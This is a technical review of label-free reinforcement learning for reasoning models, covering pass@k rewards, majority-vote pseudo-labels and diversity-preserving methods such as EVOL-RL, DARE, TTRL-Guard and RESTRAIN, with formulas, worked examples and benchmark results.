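KL penalties, entropy bonuses and clipping limits don't change the reward for a correct answer. Training can instead reward pass@k, so that several responses to a problem share the credit if any one of them is correct. This tends to keep a model's outputs more varied when labels are available. Most of that benefit disappears without labels, because the majority answer has to be used in place of the correct one.

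### Sharing a reward across several responses

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple way to reward pass@k. This method splits a problem's rollouts into sets of k, gives each set a reward of 1 if any member is correct and 0 otherwise, and assigns the set's advantage to every member. A wrong response can therefore get credit for a correct one in its set, which *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking".

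To remove the luck of the grouping, Chen and colleagues then average over every possible set. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. If W of N rollouts are wrong, the sets have a mean reward of

R̄ = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

and a standard deviation of σ = √(R̄(1 − R̄)). The advantages are

- correct response: (1 − R̄) / σ
- wrong response: (1 − R̄ − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)) / σ

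In the earlier problem with eight rollouts, two end in the correct answer, 36. With k = 4, 15 of the 70 sets of four contain no correct rollout, so R̄ is 0.79 and σ is 0.41. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.52 and each wrong one −0.17, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 in ordinary GRPO. Both are about 30% of their usual size. The two advantages always change by the same factor, so pass@k training changes how much a problem counts but not which of its rollouts are reinforced.

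The same factor appears when one differentiates 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × gradient of p

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains the weight through the chance that the other k − 1 responses all fail, since one more success matters only in that case. With k = 4, the weight is 3.4 on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.004 on one it solves 90% of the time. It exceeds 1 only when the success rate is below about 37%. Chen and colleagues find that, after division by σ, the advantages are largest in total when a quarter of the responses are correct, compared with half in ordinary training.

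Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, estimate the gradient without dividing by σ. Among n responses, a correct one gets a reward of k/n, and a wrong one gets

(k/n) × the chance that k − 1 of the other responses include a correct one

They prove that this estimate is correct on average. In the example, correct responses get 0.50 and wrong ones get 0.36. If five of the eight were correct, every set of four would include a correct response, so all eight would get the same reward of 0.50. Their experiments use a less noisy version, which credits a response only for sets that would contain no correct response without it.

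These methods have worked well with labels, but the gains varied. On a collection of logic puzzles, Chen and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k to 29.8% and its pass@1 to 17.9%, compared with 21.3% and 12.9% for ordinary training. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the advantage in pass@k shrank to 1.4 points, and pass@1 was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual reasoning. Ordinary training stalled at a pass@16 of 8%, while training with k = 8 reached 45%. On MATH, k = 8 raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Switching from k = 8 to k = 1 late in training avoided the drop in pass@1.

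Training for pass@k can lower pass@1 even when the two objectives agree on every problem. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to shared parameters, which allow an update that helps one problem to hurt another. Pass@k gives the most weight to problems the model rarely solves. If updates on those problems hurt the rest, pass@1 falls while pass@k rises.

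### Putting the majority answer in place of the correct one

The label-free version keeps these formulas and counts a response as correct if it matches the majority answer. Training then maximises the chance that at least one of k responses gives the answer the model already favours.

Rewarding the model's own top answer instead of a labelled one removes the reason for variety. With labels, an uncertain model can raise its pass@k by trying several answers, because any of them might be right. Without them, a different answer earns reward only when it is grouped with a sample that gives the top answer.

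The weight k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ still applies, but p is now the probability of the leading answer. If that answer always wins the vote, the majority reward raises its log-odds by p(1 − p), and rewarding pass@k instead multiplies this increase by the weight.

| Leading answer's share | Weight for k = 4 | Push under the majority reward | Push under pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
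| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Pass@4 is partly useful here because it almost stops reinforcing an answer once it dominates, which slows the last stage of sharpening. In the problem where five of eight rollouts wrongly end in 42, every set of four contains a 42. All the sets therefore earn the same reward under Chen and colleagues' formula, and the two correct rollouts don't receive the advantage of −1.29 that GRPO would give them. But the objective can't restore a minority answer, because the weight is never negative.

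The problem with the pass@4 reward is that it pushes an answer with a 0.2 share about 900 times as hard as one with a 0.9 share. Under the majority reward, the ratio is less than two. GRPO already favours small majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that its normalisation gives a majority response an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), where f is the majority's share. That is 2 at a share of 0.2 and 0.33 at 0.9, a ratio of six. With the pass@4 advantages, the ratio is over 80.

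Weak majorities are also the most likely to be wrong, though how much more likely depends on the task. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it tested, but never above 0.6. Agreement is an especially poor guide to correctness on GPQA. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and that for the weaker model higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy. High agreement is therefore not always a reason to trust a pseudo-label.

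Other label-free methods therefore weight problems in the opposite direction. Yan and colleagues' SCRL gives a positive label only when the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and a clear margin over the runner-up. Pass@4 amplifies the gradient when the leading answer's share is below about 37%, so it emphasizes almost exactly the problems on which SCRL withholds a positive label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* likewise proposes more cautious updates where the votes are split, and its method matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons.

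*Beyond the Mean* (2026), written for training with labels, calls pass@k's emphasis overly aggressive and uses a gentler weighting that in effect adds up the weights for every k from 1 to a maximum. With a maximum of 4, the weight is 6.6 at a share of 0.2 and 1.2 at 0.9. Without labels, this weighting would rely less on doubtful pseudo-labels, but it would also bring back the pressure on problems where one answer already dominates.

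### The direct test

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried the substitution in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 unlabeled mathematics problems, once with TTRL and once with Chen and colleagues' pass@k advantages, counting every response outside the majority as wrong. The table compares both runs with the starting model.

| Benchmark and measure | Before training | TTRL | Pass@k with majority labels |
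|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| AIME 2024, pass@16 | 35.5% | 14.9% | 27.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 7.8% | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@16 | 31.6% | 17.6% | 24.6% |
| AMC, pass@1 | 39.0% | 42.2% | 47.1% |
| AMC, pass@16 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 72.1% |

TTRL cut pass@16 by more than half on AIME 2024 and barely improved pass@1. The pass@k objective recovered about 60% of the lost pass@16 on AIME 2024, half on AIME 2025 and nearly all of it on AMC. Li and colleagues reasonably call this a failure because pass@16 stayed below the starting model's. But the objective also beat TTRL on both pass@1 and pass@16 on all three benchmarks, which is consistent with the idea that reinforcing dominant answers less helps somewhat.

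On two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA, the naive pass@k objective recovered very little of the pass@16 that TTRL lost. These scores come from a run in Li and colleagues' ablation that uses neither of their additions. It is almost certainly the naive pass@k run, since the scores match exactly on the three benchmarks above. Its pass@16 was 86.7% on MATH-500 and 75.0% on GPQA, compared with 85.3% and 74.9% for TTRL and 90.2% and 83.4% before training. The AIME figures are also fragile, since the drop from 35.5% to 27.0% amounts to two or three problems.

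Coverage fell in the comparison, but that doesn't establish that wrong pseudo-labels on hard problems were the cause. Chen and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they were. In training with labels, they reversed the rewards of 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses. Pass@1 and pass@k were lower when more rewards were reversed, and the decline continued as training went on. However, they reversed rewards regardless of which answer a response gave, whereas a wrong majority vote rewards the same wrong answer every time.

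### Response lengths narrowed first

Li and colleagues found an early sign of the decline in the standard deviation of response length. When pass@k training used true labels, it stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. With majority labels, it started at a similar level but fell to between 400 and 650 in the middle of training, before pass@k accuracy dropped.

They attribute the narrowing to repeated training on high-agreement problems, which turns varied solutions into a template. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage weights, because with their settings of 32 rollouts per update and k = 4, a problem on which 29 or more rollouts agree has no pass@k advantage. Perhaps the narrowing began while majorities were still weak, or spread from other problems through the shared parameters.

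Length may also vary less because responses are shorter. The standard deviation of length tends to fall with the average, and Zuo and colleagues saw responses shorten considerably under TTRL. Variation in length can therefore fall even if the model uses as many methods as before.

### A length reward and a self-check

Li and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-CoCoV, treats a problem according to its majority share.

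| Majority share | Pseudo-label | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.6 | Majority answer | Reward for unusual length |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Majority answer | None |
| Below 0.4 | Answer that passes a self-check | None |

For the self-check, the same model acts as a verifier. It substitutes each of up to five candidate answers back into the problem and judges it true or false eight times. The program picks the candidate with the most votes among those that pass more than half of their checks, and skips the problem if none does. The verifier is also trained, on both high-agreement and low-agreement problems. An answer still counts as right if it matches the pseudo-label, and the verifier is penalized more for accepting a wrong answer (−0.8) than for rejecting a right one (−0.3).

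The idea depends on checking being easier than solving, and the measured advantage is modest. On low-agreement problems, the verifier's pseudo-labels were at best a little over five percentage points more accurate than majority votes. But the verifier may improve with training. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar pairing earlier, reports that self-verification accuracy rose from about 55% to over 85%.

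On high-agreement problems, a response that matches the majority answer gets a bonus of

0.05 × min(|length − mean length| / standard deviation of length, 2)

If the matching responses average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, a response of 1,000 tokens gets nothing, one of 1,300 gets 0.075, and one of 600 gets the maximum of 0.1. Unusually short responses are therefore rewarded as much as unusually long ones.

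The length bonus is tiny compared with ordinary advantages, but the program normalises the advantages again after adding it. Suppose 29 of 32 rollouts agree and the program sets the undefined pass@k advantages to zero. The bonus is then the only difference between rollouts, and normalising scales it up to the size of an ordinary advantage. If the lengths follow a bell curve, each of the three dissenting rollouts, which can't earn the bonus, ends up with an advantage of about −1.2. Naive pass@k training would have given them an advantage of zero. On such a problem, the length reward encourages variety among responses with the majority answer and discourages every other answer.

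### What each part contributed

The ablation adds the two parts one after the other. These are the pass@16 scores, again for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5% | 31.6% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 83.4% |
| Naive pass@k | 27.0% | 24.6% | 72.1% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| With self-check | 28.6% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 77.1% |
| With self-check and length reward | 39.0% | 47.0% | 80.8% | 93.2% | 84.0% |

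Averaged over the five benchmarks, the self-check added 2.9 points and the length reward another 8.8. Pass@1 shows the same pattern, with gains of 1.2 and 5.4 points. This is surprising if wrong pseudo-labels on hard problems are the main obstacle, since the self-check addresses them but added less than the length reward.

However, no run used the length reward without a verifier. The closest run kept the length reward but froze the verifier, and its pass@16 on AIME 2025 was only 28.8%, below the 32.4% of the run with a trained verifier and no length reward. The length reward therefore seems to depend on a verifier that keeps improving, so the whole 8.8 points can't be attributed to the length reward alone.

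The full method nearly matched GRPO with labels, reaching a pass@16 of 70.0% against 70.2% over six benchmarks. After a further phase without the length reward, it beat the labelled run's pass@1 on the three benchmarks tested, but the labelled run had no second phase. Results were mixed for the smaller models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, whose pass@k declined slightly on AMC and GPQA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model has few high-agreement problems from which to train a verifier.

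### Does varied length mean varied reasoning?

Length is a crude measure of reasoning diversity. The same algebraic argument can take 300 tokens or 900, and an algebraic and a geometric solution can be equally long. A model could earn the length reward by adding redundant checks to some solutions and skipping steps in others.

Li and colleagues' measurements don't establish whether the length reward led the model to use new methods. Without the reward, the average response fell to about 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 600 to 800. With it, the average grew to between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens and the standard deviation to between 1,200 and 1,400, so the spread barely changed relative to the average. The clearer effect was longer responses, and longer reasoning could raise both pass@1 and pass@16 without any new methods.

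Experiments with other proxies for diversity give reason for doubt. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort correct solutions by approach, and its judgments agreed with human labels 85% of the time. Among 16 correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, they counted 2.30 distinct approaches before training and 1.79 after GRPO with labels. A method that rewards varied text maintained its own measure of diversity, but the number of approaches fell to 1.52. Pairs of solutions that used the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the extra textual variety.

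Lee and colleagues did not test length, so it might still track differences in method. But a length reward doesn't depend on a solution's content, so it would be odd if it tracked methods better than comparing the text does. Counting the approaches in TTRL-CoCoV's solutions with and without the length reward would test this. Another run that made all responses longer, without rewarding variation, would show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

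## Can a model be rewarded for novel reasoning or rare answers?

A length reward ignores a solution's content, while other methods compare content across rollouts. EVOL-RL, from *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025), gives a rollout a higher reward if its reasoning differs from that of the other rollouts. This mainly preserves different ways of reaching the majority answer. DARE, TTRL-Guard and RESTRAIN instead change how training treats answers that lose the vote, which can preserve a correct minority answer but risks preserving wrong ones too.

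### How EVOL-RL measures novelty

EVOL-RL keeps TTRL's vote and its 32 training rollouts per problem. An embedding model then turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The program scales every vector to length 1 and multiplies each pair together, which gives a matrix of similarities:

Sᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ

An entry near 1 means that rollouts i and j reason in much the same way. From this matrix, each rollout gets a novelty score:

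u = 1 − (0.5 × s̄ + 0.5 × m)

Here s̄ is the rollout's average similarity to the others in its faction, and m is its highest similarity to any other rollout for the problem. Rollouts with the majority answer form one faction, and the rest form the other. A typical solution has a high s̄, and a near copy of another solution has a high m. A rollout with s̄ = 0.90 and m = 0.96 scores 0.07, while one with s̄ = 0.70 and m = 0.80 scores 0.25.

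The program then rescales the scores within each faction, so that the least novel rollout gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With ũ for the rescaled score, the rewards are

- majority answer: 0.5 + 0.5ũ, which lies between 0.5 and 1
- any other answer: −1 + 0.5ũ, which lies between −1 and −0.5
- no numerical answer in the required format: −1

EVOL-RL also adds a token entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.003 and raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28.

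### What the reward bands protect

The bands don't overlap, so every majority rollout earns more than every minority one, however novel the minority one is. Zhou and colleagues designed them this way so that the vote determines the direction of training. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two that end in the correct answer, 36, probably resemble each other, so they would score lower on novelty than the one that ends in 7.

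| Final answer | Rollouts | Rescaled novelty | EVOL-RL reward | EVOL-RL advantage | Advantage under the majority reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 0 to 1, evenly spaced | 0.50 to 1.00 | +0.42 to +1.08 | +0.77 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 and 0.5 | −1.00 and −0.75 | −1.58 and −1.25 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.92 | −1.29 |

EVOL-RL favours an unusual way of reaching 42 over the usual one. But it makes both rollouts that answer 36 less likely, on average by slightly more than the majority reward does.

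A minority rollout gets a positive advantage only if the group's mean reward is below −0.5. If every response is valid and novelty averages 0.5 in both the majority and the minority, this requires the most common answer to appear in fewer than a sixth of the rollouts. That can happen on very hard problems early in training, but not once one answer clearly leads.

The novelty reward matters most when the rollouts agree. Under the majority reward, a unanimous group produces no update. Under EVOL-RL, the rewards in such a group differ only by novelty, and GRPO's normalisation scales those differences up. In a group of 32 with evenly spaced scores, the advantages range from about −1.7 to +1.7. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes a collapsed state unstable, because any departure from the common solution gets a higher reward. This holds for the reasoning, but the rescaling also gives equally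 large advantages to trivial differences between near copies.

EVOL-RL does not reward rare answers. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree, the remaining one is alone in its group, and the rescaling formula gives it a novelty of 0 and therefore a reward of −1. Its advantage is about −5.0, compared with −5.57 under the majority reward. EVOL-RL therefore protects diversity of reasoning among rollouts that reach the majority answer far more than it protects diversity of answers.

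### Results on competition problems

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, without the answers, and tested them on the same problems and on AIME 2025.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| | TTRL | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
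| | EVOL-RL | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 12.0% | 39.4% | 8.2% | 30.8% |
| | TTRL | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 25.4% |
| | EVOL-RL | 25.4% | 38.1% | 16.5% | 34.7% |

After TTRL, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, or five of 30 problems, with both one attempt and sixteen. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each problem either always or never, because sixteen attempts would do better than one on any problem it solves some of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model's two scores were also equal, at six problems.

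EVOL-RL avoided this. Across both models, three training sets and five benchmarks, its pass@16 was higher than TTRL's in all 30 comparisons and higher than the starting model's in 29. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, where pass@16 ended slightly below its starting value.

EVOL-RL's gain in pass@16 isn't all due to diversity, because its pass@1 rose as well. Its responses also grew longer later in training, while TTRL's stayed short. As with the length reward, longer reasoning could explain some of the gain on both measures.

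### What each part of EVOL-RL contributed

The ablation removes the three additions from the 4-billion-parameter model's training. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, and the last row averages pass@16 over the five benchmarks. These are the results of training on MATH-500:

| Benchmark | Full EVOL-RL | No higher clipping limit | No entropy bonus | Neither of these two | No novelty reward | TTRL |
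|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.8 / 93.8 | 75.1 / 91.8 | 79.5 / 93.4 | 76.3 / 92.6 | 79.3 / 88.7 | 79.3 / 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 12.2 / 31.8 | 18.3 / 38.5 | 12.8 / 38.8 | 12.1 / 27.0 | 10.0 / 28.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 11.4 / 31.3 | 14.7 / 34.3 | 12.5 / 37.4 | 11.1 / 34.8 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| AMC | 50.3 / 82.2 | 42.7 / 73.9 | 48.3 / 78.6 | 46.2 / 77.4 | 47.6 / 73.3 | 47.6 / 72.0 |
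| GPQA | 38.8 / 89.1 | 32.3 / 81.8 | 38.6 / 87.0 | 35.6 / 88.8 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 |
| Average pass@16 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 57.8 |

And these are the results of training on AIME 2024:

| Benchmark | Full EVOL-RL | No higher clipping limit | No entropy bonus | Neither of these two | No novelty reward | TTRL | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6 / 93.6 | 74.1 / 89.4 | 66.7 / 89.8 | 75.3 / 89.0 | 79.4 / 93.0 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
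| AIME 2024 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 14.1 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 31.4 | 16.6 / 26.9 | 17.7 / 35.6 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 10.0 / 32.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 8.1 / 31.1 | 6.6 / 27.8 | 9.2 / 32.2 | 15.9 / 37.4 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| AMC | 49.9 / 80.9 | 44.6 / 73.2 | 38.7 / 74.2 | 45.8 / 71.2 | 48.8 / 79.6 | 43.6 / 65.8 | 39.3 / 75.2 |
| GPQA | 38.0 / 87.8 | 35.3 / 81.5 | 34.0 / 86.2 | 37.1 / 82.0 | 37.9 / 87.1 | 35.1 / 73.5 | 34.4 / 85.6 |
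| Average pass@16 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 62.6 |

Without the higher limit and the entropy bonus, EVOL-RL is in effect TTRL plus the novelty reward. This version raised average pass@16 by about nine points over TTRL on both training sets, which is the most direct evidence that rewarding novelty helps. The higher limit and entropy bonus without the novelty reward raised it by only three points with training on MATH-500 but by nearly 15 with training on AIME 2024, so most of EVOL-RL's gain over TTRL on AIME 2024 did not require the novelty reward. Zhou and colleagues suggest that novelty matters more on easier problems, where a majority vote quickly locks the model into one template.

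One result looks wrong. Removing the entropy bonus alone gave a lower pass@1 on every benchmark than removing both the bonus and the higher clipping limit. On AIME 2024, pass@1 was 10.0% with only the bonus removed and 16.6% with both removed. The run without only the bonus scored close to the untrained model, within about one point on pass@1 and about two on pass@16. Its pass@16 was also higher than that of the run with both removed on four of the five benchmarks, as one would expect from a model that had hardly sharpened. Most likely, this run barely trained or failed, so it is weak evidence about what an entropy bonus does.

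The bonus also seems to need the higher clipping limit. With the usual limit, adding the bonus lowered pass@1 on all five benchmarks for both training sets.

### Does the novelty bonus help when labels are available?

Zhou and colleagues found that when correct labels replaced the vote, the three additions together raised pass@16 on the two AIME benchmarks by 7% to 12% and also improved pass@1. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) instead found that adding a different novelty bonus directly to the correctness reward in DAPO lowered average accuracy in mathematics at every weight tested, from 0.25 to 2, with three runs for each. A student model trained downstream of the novelty-seeking one did not show this drop in accuracy, so the exploration itself had some value.

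The bands may explain part of the difference. In EVOL-RL, novelty can never raise the reward of a rollout with the wrong label above that of one with the right label, while a bonus with a weight of 2 easily can. But even a weight of 0.25 did harm, and the two methods also measure novelty differently.

It's also unclear whether EVOL-RL's score captures new methods or just new wording. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding varied text could coincide with fewer distinct approaches. EVOL-RL's embedding model should be less sensitive to wording than a direct comparison of texts, but Zhou and colleagues didn't count the approaches in their models' solutions.

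### The risk in rewarding rare answers

Varied reasoning can't help much if it leads to a wrong majority answer. In one run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the leading answers' share approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so only minority answers could have corrected the model.

The objection to rewarding rare answers is that most of them are wrong. If a problem has one correct answer and the rollouts give six different answers, at least five of those are wrong, and if the majority answer is correct, all the others are wrong.

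*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a pure rarity reward, IPS-GRPO, which divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. If six of eight rollouts give one valid solution and two give another, the rewards are 1.33 and 4, and the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73. The rarer solution gains until both are equally common. This works because a true reward has already excluded invalid solutions. Without that check, it would push the model towards giving every answer equally often, including wrong ones.

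Label-free methods therefore need some other sign that a rare answer might be right. DARE uses the model's confidence, TTRL-Guard requires a minimum number of votes, and RESTRAIN weights each answer based on its votes.

### DARE: confident minority answers

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replace the vote with a graded reward. For each answer, the program counts the rollouts n that give it and averages their token entropy to get an uncertainty u. The answer's base reward is its share of the confidence-weighted votes:

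p̂ = (n / u) / (sum of n / u over all answers)

The program then adds a bonus for answers that are both rare and confident:

r = p̂ + α × (1 − n/M) × (1 − u)

where M is the number of rollouts and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Finally, it prunes any answer whose p̂ is below a threshold and recalculates the rewards for the rest.

Suppose the model is more certain in the two rollouts that end in 36 than in the others. With α = 0.5 and no pruning, the advantages would be as follows:

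| Final answer | Rollouts | Uncertainty | Majority reward | Base reward only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 0.4 | +0.77 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.2 | −1.29 | −0.19 | +0.99 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.29 | −2.50 | −2.45 |

Unlike EVOL-RL, DARE can make the minority answer more likely. But it would also make a wrong answer more likely if the model gave it confidently.

If all answers have the same uncertainty, the bonus has no effect under GRPO. With f for an answer's share of the rollouts, the reward is then

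r = f + α(1 − f)(1 − u) = α(1 − u) + [1 − α(1 − u)] × f

The first term is the same for every rollout and the bracket is a positive constant, so GRPO's normalisation removes both, and the advantages equal those of the base reward. Rarity alone therefore adds no reward. This limits the damage from stray errors but makes the method depend on confidence being a good guide to correctness. Du and colleagues observed that correct minority answers tend to have low uncertainty, but they tested only Qwen models, and Agarwal and colleagues suspected that confidence is a worse guide on Llama.

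The ablation isolates the bonus. All scores are pass@1.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8% | 47.3% | 24.0% | 52.9% |
| Base reward | 16.6% | 48.0% | 24.7% | 53.8% |
| Base reward and bonus | 17.2% | 48.1% | 24.3% | 54.9% |
| Base reward and pruning | 17.5% | 49.3% | 25.6% | 54.8% |
| All three parts | 19.8% | 50.2% | 26.3% | 55.7% |

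The bonus added an average of 0.35 points without pruning and lowered one of the four scores, but with pruning it added 1.2 points and raised all four. This fits the objection, since a bonus for rare answers should do better once the program has removed the rarest. The differences are small, though, given that one problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. On larger models, the whole method averaged less than one point above TTRL over five benchmarks. Du and colleagues don't report pass@k, so it is unclear whether the trained models' answers remained more varied.

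### TTRL-Guard: runners-up with enough votes

TTRL-Guard, the method of Lin and colleagues, protects a minority answer only while the vote is unsettled. The program tracks each problem's flip rate, the fraction of the last five steps in which the pseudo-label changed. When the flip rate is above 0.3, any other answer with at least 8 of the 32 votes earns a small positive reward in a separate loss, and the program trains on a mixture:

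loss = (1 − β) × majority loss + β × minority loss

β rises with the flip rate to a maximum of 0.3. Once the flip rate has stayed low for three steps, the protection switches off.

If the minority loss uses GRPO's normalisation, the size of the small reward doesn't matter, and β alone sets the strength of the minority loss. Take a group of 32 rollouts in which 14 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 8 are scattered. Each correct rollout has an advantage of −0.88 under the majority reward and +1.48 in the minority loss. At β = 0.3, its combined advantage is −0.17, compared with +0.59 for each rollout in the wrong majority. The minority loss therefore slows the decline of the correct answer in this group but doesn't reverse it.

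Lin and colleagues tested this mechanism without TTRL-Guard's other two. The scores are pass@1, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | TTRL | With the minority reward | Full TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

The minority reward raised the average by 1.8 to 3.5 points and accounted for nearly all of the full method's gain on Qwen3-4B. Another of the mechanisms, scaling down the rewards on unstable problems, did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 44.6%, although it doesn't specifically protect minority answers.

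The minimum of eight votes excludes wrong answers that appear only a few times, but a common wrong answer passes as easily as a correct one. When Lin and colleagues varied the maximum β for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy at 0.05 was about the same as with plain TTRL. Accuracy peaked at 0.3 and fell at higher values, a drop they attribute to wrong minority answers. The threshold also excludes correct answers that get fewer than a quarter of the votes, as many do on hard problems. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when the model's initial accuracy is roughly 30% to 70%.

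### RESTRAIN: every answer as a pseudo-label

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats each distinct answer in turn as if it were correct, instead of choosing a single pseudo-label. It computes the GRPO loss for each answer and adds up the losses with weights that rise with the number of votes. A parameter σ controls how even the weights are. At σ = 0 only the majority answer counts, and as σ grows the weights become equal.

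In the group of eight, each rollout's combined advantage depends on the weights:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority answer only | Weights proportional to votes | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| 36 | 2 | −1.29 | −0.42 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.62 | +0.26 |

Weighting by votes cuts the penalty on 36 to about a third. Equal weights favour the rarest answer, because GRPO gives a single matching rollout a very large advantage. If rare answers are mostly wrong, equal weights should be harmful. Yu and colleagues found that training collapsed even sooner with equal weights than with the majority answer alone.

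RESTRAIN also gives every rollout an advantage of −1, treating them all as wrong, if no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes. This penalizes rare answers rather than protecting them. Yu and colleagues justify the penalty by their finding that, on the training problems, groups with very little agreement often contained no correct rollout. The method also multiplies each problem's loss by a fixed weight, which is higher if the original model's answers to that problem agreed.

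They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged pass@1 over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| RESTRAIN with the majority answer only | 37.5% |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty for low agreement | 42.1% |
| RESTRAIN without problem weights | 47.7% |
| GRPO with labels | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN nearly matched training with labels, in large part because of the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, where it scored 80.9% and the labelled run scored 73.7%. On the other five benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 44.9%, the labelled run 46.9% and TTRL 38.7%.

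The ablation shows that using every answer is necessary for the gain but not sufficient. The model trained on only the majority answer scored below the untrained model. The model trained on all the answers, but without the penalty for low agreement, scored no better than TTRL. Protecting minority answers can't explain all of the 13.5 points lost by returning to the majority answer, because the other parts of RESTRAIN seem to do harm without the vote-based weights.

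The method is also sensitive to its settings. At σ = 0.5 the average was 51.0%, but at 0.25 it was 42.2% and at 1 it was 37.0%. Changing the penalty from 1 to 2 lowered it to 39.1%, and changing the threshold from 3 votes to 2 or 5 lowered it to about 43%. Yu and colleagues compared these settings on the same six benchmarks as the main result, so some of the lead over TTRL may come from choosing values that suited those benchmarks. A user without labels would have no direct way to find the best values.

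### Other signs that a minority answer is right

SCRL, the method of Yan and colleagues, penalizes an answer only if it is both rare and uncertain, so a rare answer that the model gives confidently is not penalized. SCRL uses the same signal as DARE's bonus but is less risky because it gives no bonus to confident errors.

*JURY-RL* uses an outside formal proof system to check the majority answer. If the check is inconclusive, the method penalizes the majority answer and rewards the others, more strongly when the majority is larger. This resists false agreement better than any rule based on votes alone, but a correct majority answer also loses probability whenever the proof system can't decide.

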